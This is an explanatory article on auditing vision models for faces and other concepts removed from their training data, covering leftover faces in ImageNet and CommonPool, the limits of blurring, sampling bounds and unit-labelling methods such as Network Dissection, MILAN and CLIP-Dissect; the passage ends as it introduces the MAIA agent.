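# Auditing vision models for concepts that were removed from their training

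## What it means to remove a concept and to look for it afterwards

Concept removal means keeping a kind of visual content, such as human faces or nudity, out of what a vision model learns. Developers edit or delete training images, or change the training procedure. An audit tests the trained model for the concept that should be absent, and audits have repeatedly found traces of it. For example, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, studied classifiers trained on a copy of ImageNet with blurred faces. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that researchers commonly use to train image classifiers. They found that the classifiers still contained units (small measurable elements of a network) that responded to clear faces.

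Evan Hernandez said in *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, MIT CSAIL's plain-language account of the work, that these models "have never seen a human face before". That is a little too strong, because a blurred face keeps its outline and colouring, and face detection misses some faces. But even a network trained on no faces at all would produce some activity in response to one, because every unit computes a number for any image, and some units will happen to give higher numbers for faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found face-selective units in networks with random weights, which had never processed a training image.

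### From pixels to activations

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. Most of the networks in these audits are convolutional, which means they process the grid with small blocks of weights called filters. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the activation at that position. The network then shifts the filter along and repeats the calculation, producing a map of activations that are high where the image matches the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. A filter applied across the image in this way is called a channel.

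The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of maps from the layer below. AlexNet, an older network used throughout this literature, has five such convolutional layers, followed by three in which every element takes input from the whole layer below. Training adjusts the weights, image after image, until the scores in the final layer match the labels.

No one specifies what the intermediate layers should represent. In the classifier that *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) mapped, early layers responded to textures and simple patterns, middle layers to things many classes share, like eyes, leaves and water, and the last layers to content close to the classes. The maps also contained many variations of people. Very few ImageNet classes name people, but people appear in many photographs of flutes, hammers and bow ties.

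*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case in a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One channel in the last convolutional layer responded to airplanes, even though "airplane" was not one of the training labels. The table shows how such a channel might respond to three images, using invented numbers and a map of only four positions.

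| Image | Activations at the four positions | Peak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner filling the frame | 30, 28, 26, 32 | 32 | 29 |
| Small airplane in a corner of the sky | 30, 2, 1, 3 | 30 | 9 |
| Bowl of fruit | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 |

An auditor who records the peak will count both airplanes as strong responses, while one who records the average may miss the small one. Bau and colleagues used the peak. Labeling an image an airplane whenever the channel's peak exceeded 23.4 distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) on photographs from outside the network's training set. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recorded the average in their study of a network trained without faces, *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*.

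The word "unit" has no settled meaning either. Bau and colleagues use it for a whole channel, while Baek and colleagues use it for a single position within a channel. Under the second definition, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 43,264 units, because it has 256 channels with 13 by 13 positions each. Baek and colleagues report about 250 face-selective units in that layer, which is 0.6% of the total, whereas 250 channels would be nearly the whole layer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) widens the term to any single number that a network computes from its input. This includes weighted combinations of channels, which researchers call directions, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

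A selective unit responds more strongly to one concept than to the other content in the test, so whether a unit appears selective depends on what that other content is. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a unit that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and to the bodies of cars. An auditor who tested this unit only on cats and fruit would report it as a cat unit. Partly for this reason, auditors also study the representation, which is the full set of a layer's activations for one image. A concept can be present in the pattern across thousands of activations even when it can't be identified from any single one.

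### Ways of removing a concept

A concept, for these purposes, is a kind of visual content that people can recognise and label. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) makes this precise with a labelling rule L_c, which returns "true" for an image x that depicts the concept c. For a training set D of images x with captions t, and a set C′ of unwanted concepts, the images to take out are

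D_C′ = {(x, t) ∈ D : L_c(x) is true for some c in C′}.

In practice, the developer can only approximate L_c, using a detector or a team of human raters. Some concepts are also hard to define. "Sexually explicit conduct", for example, is much less clear than "child", which is clear enough for someone to check whether the filter worked.

Developers can remove a concept in four main ways. They can blur or cover it and keep the rest of the picture, as Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) did with faces in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*. A plain grey box removes everything inside it, while a blur removes only part. They can also delete every image that contains the concept. Xu and colleagues did this by hand after an automatic screening, and dropped an image if either of two raters found a face in it, including a cartoon or primate face. If a collection is too large for people to inspect,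 developers can use a classifier to delete the images, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes for violent and sexual images among hundreds of millions. Finally, they can leave the images unchanged and add a penalty to the training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) applied a version of this to gender in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. A second network is trained to predict the gender of the people in the image from an intermediate layer, and training pushes the main network towards activations on which that prediction fails.

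Post-training erasure differs from removal because it starts with a finished model that has already learned the concept. Bau and colleagues switched off 20 tree-related channels in a generator of outdoor church scenes, and more than half of the tree pixels disappeared from its pictures. If trees survive such an operation, it is because the model learned them from pictures of trees and the erasure was incomplete. When a concept turns up after removal from the training data, it may have come from images that the removal missed, from related content that nobody tried to remove, or from the structure of the network itself.

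### Four claims an audit may make

"The model still knows about faces" could mean at least four things, and each calls for its own test.

- Response: some units respond more strongly to the concept than to other content. The auditor shows the network test images and compares activations.
- Readability: the representation contains enough information to tell whether the concept is present. The auditor trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen network's activations as input, and measures its accuracy on new images.
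- Use: the network's output depends on that information. The auditor performs an ablation, which sets chosen units or directions to zero or to their average, and records what the network then does worse.
- Exposure: the model reveals something about particular training images, or about the people in them. The auditor tries to recover that information from the model.

A unit can respond to a concept even when a probe cannot distinguish that concept from others. The unit for cats, foxes and cars responds to cats, but a high activation doesn't show whether the image contains a cat or a car, and if no other unit in the layer separated the two, no probe could either. That is unlikely in a layer with hundreds of channels, and the evidence on faces shows the opposite pattern. In the network that Xu and colleagues trained without faces, only two channels of the last convolutional layer met their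 criterion for face selectivity, and their selectivity was weak. They responded to faces on average 1.29 times as strongly as to the next-strongest category, compared with 3.63 times in an ordinary AlexNet. Yet a classifier trained on the whole layer recognised faces with 86.5% accuracy, not far below the 93.9% achieved with the ordinary network. An auditor who looked only at single channels would have underestimated what the layer contained.

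Untrained networks give the clearest example of information that can be read from a network but isn't used by it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) passed images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter through an AlexNet with random weights. A probe on the last convolutional layer could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. The network had not learned any task, so it could not have been using the letters to perform one. When they then trained networks to classify the images by one of the two letters, the other letter became harder to identify, but accuracy stayed above chance.

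Researchers have disagreed about whether networks rely on their selective units. Some early ablation experiments suggested that highly selective units contribute little and may even do harm. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that a unit's selectivity predicts fairly well how important it is for specific classes. When Bau and colleagues switched off four channels that responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, their scene network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important channels off, it fell to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. An auditor who measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that the network did not use those channels.

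The ski resort example also shows that a network can use what it learned from training images without exposing them. The network depends on its snow channel, but that dependence doesn't identify any slope, photographer or skier in the training set. By contrast, OpenAI reports that internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images verbatim, which could expose a private person's photograph to a stranger.

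Exposure does not depend on the other three claims either. Yang and colleagues point out that people can be recognisable by their height or clothing when their faces are hidden. A generator that reproduced a photograph with a grey box over the face could therefore still expose its subject, even if an audit for faces had found nothing.

### Which claim matters for which aim

Developers remove concepts mainly for fairness, to prevent harmful generation, and for privacy. A unit's response to a removed concept doesn't by itself show whether any of these aims has been met, but auditors can use it to choose which units to examine further.

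In fairness work, the usual worry is that a model carries information about gender or race into decisions where it has no place, so the natural test is whether that information can be read from the model. Wang and colleagues built a training set in which men and women appeared equally often with each object label. A classifier could guess the gender of the person in a picture 53% of the time from the labels alone, and 63% of the time from the outputs of a model trained on the same images. They call this predictability "leakage" and attribute the increase to unlabeled content, which balancing cannot reach. For example, if children are unlabeled and appear more often with women, a network can pick up that association. An auditor concerned with one particular decision would also have to test whether the information is used, because a downstream system may ignore information that a probe can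 read.

OpenAI filtered its training data because the model would otherwise learn to produce graphic images on request, and might sometimes do so unasked. An audit for this kind of harmful generation therefore has to test whether a prompt can make the model depict the removed concept. Finding a unit that responds to violent scenes is at most a hint that a prompt could.

An audit for privacy has to test whether the model leaks information about particular people. For instance, an attacker might try to work out whether someone's photograph was in the training set, or to extract the photograph itself. Finding units that respond to clear faces is very weak evidence about either risk. It also has little to do with why ImageNet was blurred. Yang and colleagues wanted to protect the people who appear in the published images, many of whom do not know they are there. Researchers can download those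 images, so an attacker doesn't need a model to get them. Yang and colleagues state that blurring gives no formal guarantee of privacy even for the people in the published images.

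## Checking what the removal left in the training data

The claim that a model "never saw a face" is about its training images, so an auditor should check those images before testing the model. The auditor needs to know roughly how many clear faces the removal missed and what related content it left in place.

### Finding the faces in ImageNet

To locate the faces in ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face detector, on all 1,431,093 images, which took about a day and $1,500. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then adjusted or deleted the detector's inaccurate boxes and drew new ones around any face that had none. A box had to cover at least the mouth, nose, eyes, forehead and cheeks.

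Most images needed no correction, so a careless worker could have clicked through them without looking. To catch this, the researchers put three test images with deliberately wrong boxes into every batch of 50. A worker who made two mistakes on these had to start the batch again.

The finished annotations mark 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the dataset. The share of images with a face varies widely by category. It is 97.5% for bridegrooms but only 0.1% for the rock beauty, a saltwater fish, and it exceeds half in 106 of the 1,000 categories. The annotations are likely to be less complete for crowds, because the detector returned at most 100 faces per image and any further face got a box only if a worker drew it.

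To measure the errors, two graduate students inspected 50 images from each of 20 categories where they expected the detector to do badly. Ten of these categories were kinds of mammal, whose faces a detector can mistake for human ones. The other ten were the categories with the most detected faces. The table gives the average number of errors per 50 images.

| Error | After the detector | After the workers' corrections |
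|---|---|---|
| Box around something other than a human face | 5.50 | 1.25 |
| Human face without a box | 2.15 | 0.95 |

The missed faces matter most for an audit. They averaged 0.95 per 50 images overall, but all 19 were in the ten people-heavy categories, where the average was 1.9. Maypole, volleyball and balance beam had five each. The students found no missed faces among the mammals, but the detector had made the opposite error there, drawing 32 wrong boxes on the 50 gorilla images. The workers' corrections reduced these to seven.

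At a rate of 19 missed faces per 1,000 images, the whole dataset would contain about 27,000. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because Yang and colleagues picked these categories for their difficulty and expect much better accuracy elsewhere. But even a tenth of that rate would leave about 2,700 clear faces. The students inspected validation images, which researchers use to test a network rather than train it. The same detector and workers handled both sets, so the error rates are probably similar, but an auditor should still sample the training images.

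### What a blurred face still contains

After finding the faces, Yang and colleagues blurred them in a way that avoids a hard edge around each one. The procedure enlarges every box by a tenth of its diagonal on each side. It then builds a mask M, which has the value 1 inside the enlarged boxes and 0 outside. Next it applies a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, to both the image I and the mask. The final image combines the two versions:

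I_new = M_blurred · I_blurred + (1 − M_blurred) · I

Where the blurred mask equals 1, the pixel comes entirely from the blurred image. Where it equals 0.25, near the edge of a box, the pixel is one quarter blurred image and three quarters original.

The blur radius is a tenth of the longest box diagonal in the picture, which can leave small faces visible when they appear alongside large ones. Suppose a photograph shows one face in a box of 120 by 160 pixels and another in a box of 24 by 32 pixels. The longest diagonal is 200 pixels, so the radius is 20. Blurring the mask that widely has almost no effect at the centre of the large box, but it weakens most of the mask over the small one. If the radius is the standard deviation of the Gaussian, the mask at the centre of the small face drops to about 0.39, and the original pixel keeps 61% of the weight. The small face could remain visible even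 though its box is correct. The students checked boxes, so their count would not include such a face, and an auditor should look at the finished images.

Even when the blur works as intended, it only averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail, such as the shape of an eyelid, but keeps the broad pattern of light and dark. Yang and colleagues also made a version of ImageNet in which they covered each face with a uniform grey box, using the average colour of the training images. In that version, only the size and position of the box still show where a head was.

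Both versions keep every image, and the loss of accuracy is small. Across 15 networks, top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among a network's five best guesses) fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points with blurring and 0.7 with covering. Accuracy fell much more for categories of objects close to the face, with blurring lowering it by 8.93 points for harmonicas and 8.71 for masks.

A blurred face can retain enough information to identify someone. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) blurred portraits of 40 people with YouTube's tool and trained a network on the blurred images, labelled by person. The network correctly identified the person in 57.75% of new blurred images of the same people, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. An ordinary ImageNet classifier is not given such labelled images, so this result does not show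 that a network will learn to identify people from blurred faces without being trained to.

### Deleting images instead of editing them

Xu and colleagues used a face detector and two raters to find images with faces, then deleted those images entirely. They defined a face broadly, including primate and cartoon faces as well as artwork and objects with human-like features. A face counted in any orientation, and even if part of it was missing. They then dropped every category with fewer than 640 images left, about half the usual number.

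This left 662,619 of the original 1,281,167 training images, in 736 of the 1,000 categories. The method therefore removed 48% of the images, far more than the 17% in which Yang and colleagues found a human face. Part of the difference comes from the 264 dropped categories, which held about 338,000 images if they were of average size. Xu and colleagues must then have deleted roughly 280,000 images from the categories they kept, more than the number with human faces that Yang and colleagues counted in all of ImageNet. Primates, cartoons and other human-like objects probably account for much of the excess, and cautious decisions by the detector or the raters may account for some.

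Two raters will miss fewer faces than one, but how many fewer depends on whether they miss the same ones. If each misses 10% of faces and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. But a tiny face in a dark background is hard for everyone to spot, so the true figure would be higher. An auditor should still inspect a sample of the images that were kept.

Developers can also start with a dataset collected without people in the images, such as PASS, which Yuki Asano and colleagues published in 2021 as a replacement for ImageNet. PASS has no labels, so developers cannot train an ordinary classifier on it directly. They have to use self-supervised training, in which a network learns from the images alone, for example by matching two crops of the same picture.

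### When nobody can look at every image

Checking by hand is impractical for the much larger datasets behind modern image-text models. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, contains 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Its curators relied on an automatic face detector, SCRFD, and the script that downloads the images blurs the detected faces by default. In the curators' own test, SCRFD found 90.53% of the images with faces, compared with 93.75% for Rekognition. Cost may explain their choice, since SCRFD is free. At the per-image price Yang and colleagues paid, running Rekognition on all of CommonPool would have cost about $13 million.

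*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) measured how many faces the blurring had missed. The researchers ran Rekognition on 100,000 randomly selected images and compared its results with the boxes from SCRFD. In 1,445 images, Rekognition reported a face and SCRFD reported none. The researchers checked these images by hand and found real human faces in 854. Another 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and the remaining 234 were false alarms.

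A rate of 854 in 100,000 corresponds to about 109 million images in the full dataset. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 119 million and state their main result as "at least 100 million". Their interval is slightly wider than the one a standard calculation would give, about 102 to 117 million, because they applied a Bonferroni correction, which allows for the greater chance of error when one study makes several estimates.

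The interval reflects only the random sampling of 100,000 images, and the true number is probably higher. The researchers never saw faces that both detectors missed, and they did not count images in which SCRFD found only some of the faces. Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD in about 3,000 images, but the researchers checked by hand only the 1,445 in which SCRFD found none.

The curators' own test allows a rough estimate of how many images SCRFD failed on. SCRFD detected faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, and about 76% of its detections in the curators' test were correct, which suggests about 19,000 images with real faces. If those are 90.53% of all the images with real faces, SCRFD failed on about 2,000 more. That is 2% of the sample, or roughly 250 million images in all of CommonPool. The curators counted an image as a success only if SCRFD had found every clearly visible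 face in it, so this estimate includes the partial failures that Hong and colleagues left out.

In the same audit, Hong and colleagues searched captions for personal details and found 139 images that showed a human face. Of these, 20 (14%) had no box that would trigger the blur. Because the researchers found the images through their text, this result doesn't depend on which faces a second detector can find. The sample is small and unusual, however, because every caption named a person and mentioned their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

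The number of missed faces is also a poor measure of how much a network could learn from them. Most of the missed faces that Hong and colleagues found were in boxes smaller than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), but many were large and clear. On average, the images with missed faces were darker than those with detected faces, and Rekognition estimated the people in them to be younger. The faces that an automatic blur misses are therefore not a random sample, so a network trained on them may learn some kinds of face better than others.

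An auditor also has to establish which images the model trained on. CommonPool is a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. When Hong and colleagues did so in April 2025, 21.4% of the links in their portion failed. Users can also turn off face blurring with a single setting, so the dataset's documentation can't show whether a model trained on CommonPool saw blurred or clear faces.

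### How many images to inspect

Comparing two detectors gives a lower bound on the number of missed faces, because some faces escape both. Inspecting a random sample by eye gives an upper bound, even if the auditor finds nothing.

Suppose that a fraction p of the training images contain a missed face. The chance that one randomly chosen image has none is 1 − p, and the chance that n such images all have none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

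(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an auditor inspects a random sample of 3,000 training images and finds no face that the removal missed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the share of images that still contain one. For the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, that is about 1,280 images. If more images than that contained a missed face, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one of them over 95% of the time.

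Even if a sample of 3,000 images contains no faces, the network could therefore have seen a face in more than a thousand training images. Lowering that limit to 128 images would take a clean sample of 30,000. If only one image with a face remains, an auditor who inspects half the dataset has only a 50% chance of finding it. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take inspecting 95% of the dataset, or about 1.2 million images, so in practice sampling can support a claim that a model saw few faces, but not that it saw none.

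The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every face. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or about 1,600 images. The auditor can measure this share by mixing in images with known faces, much as Yang and colleagues tested their workers. Finding one face that the removal missed among the 3,000 images also raises the upper bound, from 0.1% to about 0.16%, or roughly 2,000 images.

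The sample must also be random, because a rate measured on selected categories applies only to those categories. Auditors will find missed faces faster in crowded categories such as volleyball, so concentrating on them is a sensible way to learn what kinds of error the removal made. Likewise, the students' finding of no missed faces in 500 mammal images applies only to such images, and by the rule of three it is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6% among them.

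### What remains after a perfect removal

Even if no human face remained, the training data would still contain things that resemble faces or appear with them. Animal faces are the clearest example. A dog has two eyes above a nose and a mouth, and ImageNet has many categories of dog. Xu and colleagues deleted apes and monkeys but not other animals. In the blurred version of ImageNet, many animal faces remain visible because workers removed most of the boxes that the detector had wrongly drawn on gorillas and dogs.

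Statues, dolls and drawings may remain too, depending on how the developer defines a face. Hong and colleagues did not count the 357 drawings and cartoons as missed faces, which is reasonable for a study of privacy. Xu and colleagues used a stricter definition that would include those images and raise the estimate for CommonPool from 109 million to about 155 million. An auditor should decide what counts as a face before counting, and use the same definition when choosing test images.

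Blurring and covering also leave the rest of the person in the picture. Faces appear in 59% of the images in ImageNet's clothing categories and 48% of those in its musical instrument categories, so the edited images still show many collars, shoulders and hands around the blurred faces, which can carry information about the person. Models trained on the blurred version of CommonPool could classify people's race and gender far better than chance. The dataset's curators suggested that the models might be using cues outside the face, or that the blurring had missed some faces. Hong and colleagues confirmed in their audit that it had missed many, but did not show how much either source contributed.

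If a model learns from text as well as images, captions matter too, because they may name a person whose face has been blurred or describe their appearance. Hong and colleagues found captions that gave someone's full name together with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. An auditor can skip this check for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which learns from category labels rather than captions.

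Finally, the model may include parts that learned the concept from other data. Developers often start from a pretrained network or attach a pretrained text or image encoder. If either learned from pictures of faces, cleaning the new training data won't remove what it learned. Xu and colleagues avoided this by starting from random weights. Their face detector had been trained on faces, but they used it only to choose which images to delete, and none of its weights went into the network. An auditor should ask the developer where every set of starting weights came from and what data each component was trained on.

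## Searching the network unit by unit

An auditor can estimate how many clear faces the training data contains, but has to search the network itself to find out whether it responds to faces. A large network has thousands of channels, too many to study one at a time, so the auditor uses software to give each channel a short label, then closely examines those labeled with the removed concept.

### The steps of the search

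The auditor first chooses test images, which must include the removed concept. Blurred photographs contain almost no clear faces, so they can't reveal a unit that responds to clear faces. For a network trained on blurred ImageNet, the unblurred ImageNet validation set is a natural choice. It has 50,000 images, and about 17% of them show a human face if the set resembles the rest of the dataset.

The auditor then runs every test image through the network and records each channel's activations. For each channel, the software saves the images that activate it most strongly as its exemplar set and marks the regions where the channel was active. A labelling method uses the exemplar set, or the full record of activations, to assign the channel a word or phrase.

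Next, the auditor searches the labels for words that name the concept. For faces, the search terms should include "face", "head" and "eyes", but also "portrait" and "people", because labels may describe the same content differently. The search will also return false matches, such as a channel for clock faces, so the auditor then checks the exemplar sets of the selected channels.

When inspecting an exemplar set, the auditor should check that the concept lies inside the marked regions and count how many images show it there. Some images will show it by chance. For example, if 17% of the test images contain a face, a random draw of 15 will include two or three on average. About one draw in 700 will include eight or more, so a network with thousands of channels could produce a few such sets even if none of its channels responded to faces.

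### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) label a channel by comparing where it is active with where people have marked a concept. They combined several existing datasets into one called Broden, which covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Annotators had outlined most of these concepts pixel by pixel, but scenes and textures have one label for the whole image.

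For each channel k, the method sets a threshold T_k that the activation a_k exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over all the images:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

It then enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between positions by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the active region, M_k(x). The pixels that carry the label for concept c form the labelled region, L_c(x). The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area in both regions by the area in at least one of them, after adding up each area over the images:

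IoU = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The table works through an invented example with three images.

| Image | Active pixels | Face pixels | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 200 | 400 | 150 | 450 |
| Two people in a park | 100 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Clock on a wall | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 700 | 200 | 900 |

The channel's score for faces is 200/900, or 0.22. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the channel with the highest-scoring one.

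A cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share only 8% of their area, so a channel labelled "face" may be active mostly on other things. The cutoff is still well above chance, since two random regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025.

The method can also miss a good detector if the concept is rare in the test images. The active region always covers about 0.5% of the pixels. If faces covered only 0.01%, a channel that was active on every face pixel would score no more than about 0.02. The auditor therefore needs test images with plenty of faces.

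Bau and colleagues asked raters to judge Network Dissection's labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The raters saw 15 images per channel with the most active regions highlighted. In the last convolutional layer, they agreed with an existing human description for 194 of the 256 channels. For those 194, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Network Dissection did worse there because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found in that layer.

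The biggest weakness is the fixed vocabulary. A channel that responds to a concept outside Broden will get a low score or a misleading label, so the auditor should first check that Broden includes the removed concept. The 2020 study of individual units by Bau, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hand-drawn outlines with the output of a segmentation model, which marks objects automatically. This saves labour, but the model can only mark concepts it has learned.

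Network Dissection is the better choice when outlines of the concept exist and the exact location matters. For example, if a network was trained on images with blurred faces, the collars and hair in those images were still sharp. Comparing regions can show whether a channel responds to faces or to the clothing just below them.

### How MILAN writes a description

MILAN, the method that *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced, describes units in free text instead of choosing from a list. In a convolutional network, the units it describes are whole channels. Its exemplar set for unit i contains the inputs x whose activation f_i(x) exceeds a threshold η_i:

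E_i = {x : f_i(x) > η_i}

The threshold is the 0.99 quantile of the unit's activations, so only the top 1% exceed it. In practice, MILAN uses the 15 images with the highest activations and marks the regions where the activation exceeds the threshold.

The most probable description of such a set is often too general to be useful. "People" fits a set of faces, but it also fits a set of hands or coats. MILAN therefore compares two probabilities: p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe this exemplar set with the words d, and p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. The difference between their logarithms is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

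pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Subtracting the second term favours descriptions that are unusual in general but likely for this unit. At full strength it also penalises ordinary words like "the" and tends to produce garbled phrases, so Hernandez and colleagues reduce it with a weight λ of 0.2:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The table compares three descriptions of a unit whose exemplars show human faces, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

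| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | PMI | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| human faces | 0.08 | 0.004 | 3.00 | −1.42 |
| faces chin human | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 5.30 | −3.91 |

"People" has the highest probability for this set, and the garbled phrase has the highest PMI because almost nobody would write it. Only the weighted score selects "human faces". With a weight of 0.2, a description that is a tenth as common as another wins if it is at least 63% as probable as the other for the exemplar set, since 10^(−0.2) is about 0.63.

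To estimate these probabilities, Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks, including classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer. For each unit, three people on Mechanical Turk looked at the exemplar set and wrote a sentence about what the marked regions had in common. The researchers trained a caption model on these descriptions to estimate p(d | E). It takes all 15 images as input and gives most weight to the marked regions. They trained a separate language model on the descriptions alone to estimate p(d).

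MILAN can't score every possible sentence, so it uses beam search, building descriptions word by word and keeping the 50 most probable under the caption model at each step. It then ranks the final 50 by weighted PMI. MILAN can choose a specific description only if that description is among those 50, so MILAN has trouble naming anything that was rare in its training data.

The caption model was itself trained on clear faces, because otherwise it couldn't name them. This doesn't affect the audited network, because the caption model only takes that network's exemplars as input and doesn't change the network's weights.

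### How accurate MILAN's descriptions are

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks whose units they had left out of its training. They compared its descriptions with people's descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's vectors for their words. The table also gives the average BERTScore between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

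| Network and its training data | MILAN | Network Dissection | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .38 | .24 | .25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .37 | .21 | .27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | .35 | .25 | .21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | .31 | .22 | .17 |

MILAN's descriptions matched people's descriptions more closely than people's matched each other, probably partly because MILAN writes short, typical phrases. Its descriptions average 2.7 words, against 4.5 for people, who add details that differ from one person to the next. The higher agreement doesn't mean that MILAN's descriptions are better. Because agreement between people is low, a score of .35 also can't be read as a rate of correct labels. Hernandez and colleagues present the test only as a sanity check.

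MILAN also failed on several units. It described a unit for sea life as "similar color patterns". For a unit that was active on crowds, its description was "athletes", which matched the rest of the picture instead of the marked region. For a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, its description omitted the cupcakes.

In a search for faces, if MILAN described the wrong region of an image, it would label a channel for hats or collars as a face channel. The auditor can catch that error by looking at the exemplars. Vague labels are more dangerous, because a face channel labelled "similar color patterns" will not come up in the keyword search.

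A separate experiment gives better evidence that the labels can be right, at least when they name text. Hernandez and colleagues trained a small classifier on pictures of ten classes, half of which had the class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with random names in the corner. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 channels the researchers examined. Switching off just 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while switching off channels chosen without the labels raised it by less than one point. The researchers used the test pictures to decide how many channels to switch off, but the gain was still 3.1 points when they chose the number without those pictures.

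MILAN is the better choice for auditing convolutional networks like those it was trained on, especially when nobody can list in advance what the units might respond to. Hernandez and colleagues used it to look for face units in networks trained on blurred images.

### Labelling with image-text models

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to turn images and texts into lists of numbers. An image's list and a text's list are similar when the text describes the image.

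The method has three steps. First, CLIP scores every test image i against every entry j in a word list:

P_ij = I_i · T_j

Here I_i is CLIP's list of numbers for the image, T_j is its list for the word, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The standard word list contains the 20,000 most common English words. Second, the auditor records the channel's average activation on each test image. Third, the method finds the word that best fits the 100 images with the highest activations, using a formula much like MILAN's weighted PMI. The formula lowers the scores of words that also fit the other channels' top images.

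CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50, a common classifier, in under four minutes. On the same hardware MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than four hours.

To measure accuracy, Oikarinen and Weng used the network's final layer, where each unit stands for one class and the right label is known. CLIP-Dissect chose from the 1,000 class names and labeled 95% of the units correctly. Accuracy fell to 46% when the test images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures covering different classes. The right labels for units in earlier layers aren't known, so Oikarinen and Weng examined 500 randomly chosen units and judged the labels a good match for about 65% of them on average.

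CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a concept that none of the test images show. With test images from CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, it named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units. An auditor still needs test images with faces, because the method missed most of the breeds and the auditor can't confirm a "face" label by eye if no exemplar contains a face.

The method scores whole images and ignores where the channel was active, so it may label a channel for shirts "face" if the same pictures show both. Averaging also weakens the response to a small face in a large picture. The labels are limited by CLIP's accuracy on the subject, which may be poor for specialised images such as those in astronomy.

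CLIP-Dissect is the best choice for a quick first pass over many networks. The auditor can also rank every channel by its score for the word "face" instead of reading only each channel's top label. That way, the auditor can still find a channel for which "smile" scored slightly higher than "face".

### Agents that run their own experiments

If every face in a channel's exemplar set has hair above it, those images may not show whether the channel responds to faces or to hair. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, can make new images to distinguish the two. It is an agent built on a language model that also accepts images, and it writes short programs to test one unit at a time.

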